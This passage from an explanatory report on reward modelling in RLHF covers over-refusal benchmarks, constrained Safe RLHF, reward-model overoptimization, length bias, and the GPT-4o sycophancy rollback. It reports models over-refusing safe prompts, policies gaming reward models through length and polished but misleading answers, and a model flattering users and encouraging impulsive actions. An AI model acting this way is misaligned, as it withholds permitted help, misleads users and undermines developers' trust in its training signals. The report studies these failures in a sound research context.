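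GPT-4's results show that a model can refuse almost every unsafe prompt in such a test while refusing few safe ones. Most of its mistakes involved private information about fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. Röttger and colleagues noted that OpenAI may have been willing to accept such refusals to protect real people's privacy, and they considered some over-refusal reasonable if it makes a model much safer.

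Like Meta's borderline set, XSTest measures a weakness but doesn't measure how often users encounter it. Its prompts are short English questions, and some are unlikely in real use, such as why white grapes shouldn't have children. The researchers also found that small changes in wording could turn a refusal into an answer.

### Safety as a limit

Meta's rule rewards a safer answer to a tagged prompt even when a less cautious answer would have been safe enough. *Safe RLHF* (2023), by Dai and colleagues, instead treats safety as a limit. One model scores helpfulness, as usual, and a cost model gives higher scores to more harmful answers. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) summarizes the aim as follows:

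maximize the average of r(x, y), while keeping the average of c(x, y) at or below d

Here r is the helpfulness score, c is the cost and d is the limit the developers choose. The usual KL penalty still applies.

For the limit to mean anything, a given cost has to represent the same degree of harm on every prompt, which comparisons alone can't guarantee. The cost model therefore learns from safety labels as well, much like Meta's safety model. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives its loss for answers A and B, where A is the more harmful:

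loss = −log σ(c(A) − c(B)) − log σ(s(A) × c(A)) − log σ(s(B) × c(B))

The label s is 1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the usual comparison loss. The other two terms push the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. For an unsafe answer, its label term adds 0.13 to the loss if the model assigns a cost of 2, but 2.13 if the model wrongly assigns a cost of −2.

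To enforce the limit, developers turn it into a penalty and train the policy on

r(x, y) − λ(c(x, y) − d)

This λ sets how much each unit of cost subtracts from the reward. (In Anthropic's experiment, λ was the weight of the harmlessness comparisons in training the reward model.) Training alternates between updating the policy and updating λ based on a moving average of recent costs. λ rises when the average is above the limit, which penalizes harmful answers more, and falls when the average is below it, which gives helpfulness more weight.

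For example, suppose the limit is 0 and the policy can write either of two answers.

| | Reward | Cost | Total when λ = 0.5 | Total when λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful but harmful answer | 3 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Cautious answer | 1 | −1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The harmful answer has the higher total when λ is 0.5, and the cautious one does once λ rises above two thirds. Developers don't have to choose λ, since it rises until the average cost is within the limit. The method also needs no tags, and an answer's total changes gradually with its cost instead of jumping at a cutoff.

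However, the limit applies only to the average cost. If 99 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, and the policy stays within a limit of 0 despite one extremely harmful answer. The policy can also offset harmful answers by giving unnecessarily cautious answers to other prompts. Meta's cutoff applied to every answer separately, so a very safe answer to one prompt couldn't make up for a dangerous answer to another.

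*BeaverTails* (2023), which applied the same method, provides some evidence for scoring helpfulness and safety separately. On its test set, helpfulness scores had no significant correlation with whether an answer was labeled safe, so a high helpfulness score was not a reliable sign of safety. The two goals could still conflict on some prompts. Helpful answers could be less safe on hostile prompts and safer on ordinary ones, which would cancel out in the overall correlation.

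### Later versions of the split

Researchers later built on the separate reward and cost models. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extended the method to models that take images as well as text, and kept the alternating updates of the policy and λ. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* proposed a fixed penalty for exceeding the cost limit.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes three other methods that address the weakness of a limit on average cost or simplify training. HC-RLHF (2025) replaces the average limit with a safety guarantee that holds with high probability. RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs, so that many safe answers can't offset a few terrible ones. SafeDPO (2025) trains the language model directly on labeled data, without reinforcement learning.

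All three change the model's weights, so the balance between helpfulness and safety is built into the finished model. The 2026 paper's method, LARA, leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates an answer. Glaese and colleagues had recommended in 2022 that developers make this trade-off adjustable after training. An adjustable balance would suit a general assistant because a children's homework service and a computer security testing company might want the same model to refuse different requests.

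## Whether a higher reward meant a better answer

Reinforcement learning trains a policy to score higher, however developers combine the scores for helpfulness and safety, and this is useful only if higher-scoring answers are better. A reward model can predict labelers' choices well on answers like those in its training data but misjudge answers from a policy that has trained against it for a long time. The labelers' choices can also be wrong.

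### Whether people liked the assistants

The most direct evidence for reward models is that people preferred the assistants trained with them. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers compare models' answers to prompts from customers whose requests weren't in the training data. Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 ± 3% of the time, and 71 ± 4% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Labelers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate.

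The comparison with GPT-3 overstates what the reward model contributed, because InstructGPT had also learned from example answers. But OpenAI's supervised model had learned only from such answers, and labelers also preferred InstructGPT to that model, 73.4 ± 2% of the time, so reinforcement learning did improve the answers considerably.

InstructGPT also improved on some measures other than preference. On tasks where the prompt contains the facts, it made up information in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. But reinforcement learning made it worse than GPT-3 on some public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these declines by continuing to train the policy on ordinary text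 during reinforcement learning, and labelers liked the answers just as much.

Bai and colleagues compared Anthropic's models with professional writers, whom they hired to compose conversations between a user and a nearly ideal assistant. The models then answered the same prompts. To avoid picking out the best answers, the researchers generated 17 for each prompt and used the one their reward model ranked in the middle. Crowdworkers preferred answers from the model trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness to the writers' answers 56% of the time (about 57% according to the paper's introduction), and answers from the model trained only for helpfulness 51% of the time.

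The researchers warned against concluding much from this, because many of the writers' prompts were "softball questions" and few resembled requests where an assistant would be of much practical use. They expected their models to fall well short of a skilled human assistant working by chat, even one without internet access.

Meta compared Llama 2-Chat with a March 2023 version of ChatGPT on more than 4,000 prompts. Three people judged each pair of answers, and they judged only the last answer in each conversation. The largest Llama 2-Chat won 36% of the comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. The prompts included no coding or reasoning. The judges also disagreed more often when models were close in quality, as these two were.

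Meta used its own reward models to compare Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT. Because these might be biased toward the model trained to score well on them, Meta also used GPT-4 as a judge. GPT-4 chose Llama 2-Chat less often than the reward models did, but still more than 60% of the time. Human judges, who saw different prompts, chose it in about 53% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

### Predictions on familiar answers

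If one answer scores 2 points above another, the formula behind the reward model predicts that people will choose it 88% of the time. To test such predictions, Bai and colleagues kept 35% of their comparisons out of training, instead of the usual 5%, and checked how often people had chosen the higher-scoring answer in those comparisons at each score gap.

The predictions were generally accurate, though models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data gave slight underestimates. For familiar kinds of answers, developers can therefore use an increase in reward to estimate how much more often people will prefer the policy's answers.

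The reward model's predictions were less reliable among the best answers. When Bai and colleagues considered only pairs in which both answers scored above some threshold, accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. One reason was that the training data contained few very good answers, which led Anthropic to collect fresh comparisons. Another was that two high-scoring answers usually have similar scores, so the reward model has less basis for choosing between them. A policy trained to raise its score writes more and more high-scoring answers, so the researchers expected diminishing returns from further training.

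Meta tested its reward models against grades for individual answers rather than choices between answers. Three annotators graded each answer from 1 to 7, and the reward models' scores generally rose with the grades. This wasn't guaranteed, because the models were trained only to compare answers to the same prompt. The result suggests that high scores on different prompts meant roughly similar quality, at least on Meta's test prompts.

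### Two reward models that stopped agreeing

The surest way to detect overoptimization is to have people judge the policy at many points during training, but this is slow and expensive. As a cheaper test, Bai and colleagues split about 140,000 comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and used the other only to score the policy's answers. Both scores should rise if the policy improves, but the second model's score should fall behind if the policy learns to exploit mistakes peculiar to the first.

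The two reward models gave similar average scores until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the one used for training gave higher average scores than the other. The researchers repeated the test with policies of seven sizes, and the scores eventually diverged in every case. Larger reward models were more robust. When each policy trained against a reward model of its own size, the policies trained against small reward models eventually received low scores from the 52-billion-parameter reward model.

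Agreement between the two reward models in this test doesn't prove that the answers are good. Both halves of the data came from the same crowdworkers, so both models could learn the same mistakes, and a policy could exploit those mistakes without causing any disagreement. The researchers acknowledged that this made the test inconclusive.

Meta ran a similar check with a more general reward model, trained on public comparisons that other people had labeled. It saw no divergence and thought its regular updates with fresh comparisons might have prevented it.

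### How reward grew with the KL divergence

For much of reinforcement learning, Anthropic's policies followed a simple pattern:

gain in reward ≈ c × √KL

Here KL is the policy's divergence from its starting model and c is a constant. Quadrupling the divergence therefore doubles the gain. A policy that has gained 1 point at a divergence of 10 should have gained about 2 points at 40 and 3 at 90.

Bai and colleagues explained the pattern by considering a small change of size ε to the policy. The starting model hadn't trained on this reward, so a change in the right direction should raise its reward roughly in proportion to ε. The KL divergence has its minimum, zero, at the starting policy, so it grows in proportion to ε². The reward therefore grows with the square root of the divergence.

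The researchers were surprised that such a simple relation held for so much of training. They speculated that, while it holds, reinforcement learning may mainly make a model more likely to give good answers it could already write, rather than teach it new skills. They used a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.001). Even at a divergence of 100, it subtracted only 0.1 points from the reward, so they thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

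However, the relation describes the reward model's scores, which can keep rising as it predicts after people stop finding the policy's answers any better. Bai and colleagues therefore had crowdworkers compare versions of their final policies from different points in training. The policies improved, but significantly less than the reward model predicted.

A significant part of the gap came not from overoptimization but from using the reward model's scores on one kind of conversation to predict people's choices on another. During training, the policy added one answer to a conversation that earlier models had written. In the crowdworker tests, the two models being compared wrote every answer in the conversation. When the researchers applied the reward model to the conversations from these tests, its predictions came much closer to people's choices.

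They also checked whether the reward model ranked answers correctly but exaggerated how much better one was than another. They recalculated the policies' ratings using only which answer in each pair scored higher, not by how much. This made little difference. The gap that remained on the crowdworkers' own conversations is the better evidence that the reward model had overrated the policy.

### A reward model in place of people

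Measuring overoptimization precisely takes many human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided collecting these by treating the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as if they were the truth. They used this "gold" reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons and tested them on the rest. They then optimized policies against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

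The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d = √KL, two formulas described the gain in gold score:

- Choosing the best of n answers: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimization lowers it. For example, with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, choosing the best of n answers gives the following results.

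| Answers drawn for each prompt | KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 0.75 |

In this example, the best of 22,000 answers would be no better for users than the best of six. Gao and colleagues proposed the first formula after drawing up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then tested it with 60,000. It predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data they already had.

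Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance, whatever their size. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, while repeating the same ones four times did not improve it.

The policy with 6 billion parameters didn't exploit the proxy more than the one with 1.2 billion. Both reached their highest gold scores at about the same KL divergence, and the proxy overestimated both by about the same amount. This is mildly reassuring about OpenAI's decision to train its 175-billion-parameter policy with a much smaller reward model, but the experiment compared only two policy sizes.

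The KL penalty worked no better than stopping training early. At a given divergence, policies trained with the penalty had higher proxy scores than those trained without it, but the same gold scores. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings. If it holds more generally, developers can use the penalty to limit a policy's divergence, but they can't expect it to produce better answers at a given divergence.

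### Why the gold score fell

Gao and colleagues connected their curves to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The mildest form comes from random error. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise vary equally from answer to answer. If someone selects an answer whose proxy score is 4 points above average, about 2 of those points will come from the gold score and the other 2 from noise. The answer is not as good as its proxy score suggests, but a higher proxy score still means a better answer on average.

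Such noise can't explain the eventual fall in the gold score, which Gao and colleagues attributed mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If the longer answers in that data are always better, a proxy may learn to reward length, and the policy can then write answers far longer than any the proxy was trained on. In other experiments with InstructGPT, they had seen policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

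Their method can detect only disagreements between the proxy and the gold reward model. If people's choices don't match what they really want, the gold model learns the same error, and a policy can exploit it without lowering the gold score. Both reward models also used the GPT-3 architecture, so they may have shared more mistakes with each other than a reward model shares with people.

### How much optimization a dataset can support

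Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes one:

gain ≈ proportional to √min(log M, K)

Allowing the policy more KL divergence helps until the limit reaches about log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Beyond that point, the policy needs more comparisons to improve.

The proof treats the quality of each answer as an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A dataset of M comparisons contains at most 2M different answers, and in this simplified model the comparisons provide no information about any others. The policy therefore can't do better on average than the best of those 2M answers. The expected quality of that best answer is at most σ√(2 log 2M) above the average, a limit that rises only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of answers.

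Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the largest achievable gain by only about 40%, according to the formula. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the experimental results, even though real reward models do apply what they learn to answers they have never seen.

Removing the reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, and uses GPT-4 to judge the trained models' answers. As the models moved away from their starting point, their answers improved and then got worse. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit this curve well.

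### Mistakes that labelers share

More robust reward models would not help with errors that labelers don't notice. Anthropic's crowdworkers often chose answers with dead links, and its reward models scored a confident but wrong account of American elections much higher than an answer that admitted ignorance.

The election question came from a set of comparisons that Anthropic's researchers had written to test for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The reward models chose the better answer 86% of the time, while people in a separate test averaged 75%. But in all three comparisons that the reward model got wrong with high confidence, one answer was honest but unhelpful, and the other was polished but contained misleading information.

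The comparison with professional writers included a similar case. The writer and Anthropic's model were both asked about the origin of the word "gaol". The writer traced it to the Old French "gayole" and the Medieval Latin "gabiola". The model instead gave "gaolie" and "gaolium", and added that people still use "gaol" for low-security prisons. Bai and colleagues thought most readers would need a reference book to spot the model's mistakes. They concluded that human feedback does not penalize errors that are subtle enough, and that it may be the wrong way to train models to be honest.

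### Length

Length is easier to measure than truth, so it is a clearer test of what reward models learn. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal and colleagues trained policies in three settings and found that most of the increase in reward came from longer answers. Training with a reward based on length alone reproduced most of the policies' improvement over supervised models.

A preference for length can be justified. Instructions for changing a tire that leave out the jack are shorter and worse. Gao and colleagues gave the example of informative answers, which are better and also tend to be longer. A reward model trained on such answers may learn to use length as a sign of quality, which works well until a policy starts adding words without adding information.

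To separate the two explanations, researchers have to compare answers of equal length or change the style without changing the content. Stiennon and colleagues' policy, for example, still beat the human-written summaries at equal length. RM-Bench, a test described in *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), checks whether reward models detect small changes in content and whether differences in style skew their scores.

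In the experiments on direct alignment, correcting for length during training changed how well the models did at each KL divergence, but it didn't reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models allowed less divergence, relied more on simple features such as length. These results suggest that length is only one of the features a policy can exploit. They don't show that length was irrelevant, because GPT-4 was the judge and may have favored long answers.

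### Benchmarks for reward models

Until 2024, developers had few public tests for comparing reward models. *RewardBench* (2024) provided one, with 2,985 prompts covering chat, reasoning and safety. Each prompt came with a better and a worse answer, and a reward model was counted correct if it scored the better one higher.

A good score on the benchmark didn't guarantee a good policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the best reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse results in reinforcement learning. This may be because developers had begun to choose reward models by their RewardBench scores, which would be another example of Goodhart's law.

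*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test than the original RewardBench. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts were unreleased requests that people had typed to chatbots, so reward models were unlikely to have trained on them. For most prompts, the model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing is right 25% of the time instead of 50%. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on average than they had on the original.

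An 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series had the highest average, 84.1%. Its results varied widely.

| Domain | What the reward model has to recognize | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | An answer that stays on the question | 98.4% |
| Safety | A correct decision to help or refuse | 96.7% |
| Factuality | An answer without factual errors | 84.6% |
| Ties | Several answers that are equally right | 81.2% |
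| Math | A correct solution | 77.6% |
| Precise instructions | An answer that obeys a condition, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3% |

It did best on answers a person could judge at a glance and worst on those that needed careful checking. This fits the weaknesses in Anthropic's data, although Skywork's labels came mostly from language models.

The questions about ties test how a reward model scores equally correct answers, which ordinary accuracy doesn't measure. If a user asks for a color of the rainbow, "red" and "green" are both correct, but a reward model trained on comparisons may still score one much higher. Reinforcement learning would then teach the policy to give that color every time. Part of the score for this domain therefore depends on whether the score gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones.

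Malik and colleagues found that scores on their benchmark were a good guide to how well a reward model would choose the best of several answers, but a less reliable guide to how well it would work in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning could also give much worse results if the reward model and the policy came from different families of language models. Meta had built its reward models from its own chat models in 2023 for a related reason.

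### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is harder to detect than length because the user often likes the answer. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023) examined Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and found that people were more likely to choose an answer if it matched the user's views. They were also more likely to choose a truthful answer, but both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

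As with length, some of the preference for agreement is reasonable. An answer may match a user's opinion because the opinion is right, and a user who asks for a vegetarian recipe should get one. But a policy can also learn to agree with users when they are wrong.

### The GPT-4o rollback

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. The company began to reverse the update three days later because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

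OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail a few days later. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, and the GPT‑4o update had added one based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

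In a hypothetical case, the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the user signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the user signal is added with a weight of 0.3, the candid answer still wins by 0.4 points, but at a weight of 0.6 the flattering answer wins by 0.2. A useful signal can therefore change a policy's behavior once it counts for too much.

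The thumbs-up and thumbs-down data came from users, not from labelers comparing answers. Users rate a single answer to their own question, without written instructions and usually without an alternative. OpenAI acknowledged that such feedback can favor agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a broad effect.

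The episode is good evidence about the risks of user feedback, but it can't show that labelers' comparisons had kept the earlier versions honest, because OpenAI didn't say how it had trained the primary signal.

OpenAI's tests before the release failed for a similar reason. The new model did well on the standard evaluations, but none of them tested for sycophancy. A small group of users also tried the model and seemed to like it, but that trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions that had become a reward, so it was poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to please people. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the user results were positive. It later called this the wrong decision, began adding tests for sycophancy, and promised to block future releases over concerns about a model's behavior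 even when user trials looked good.
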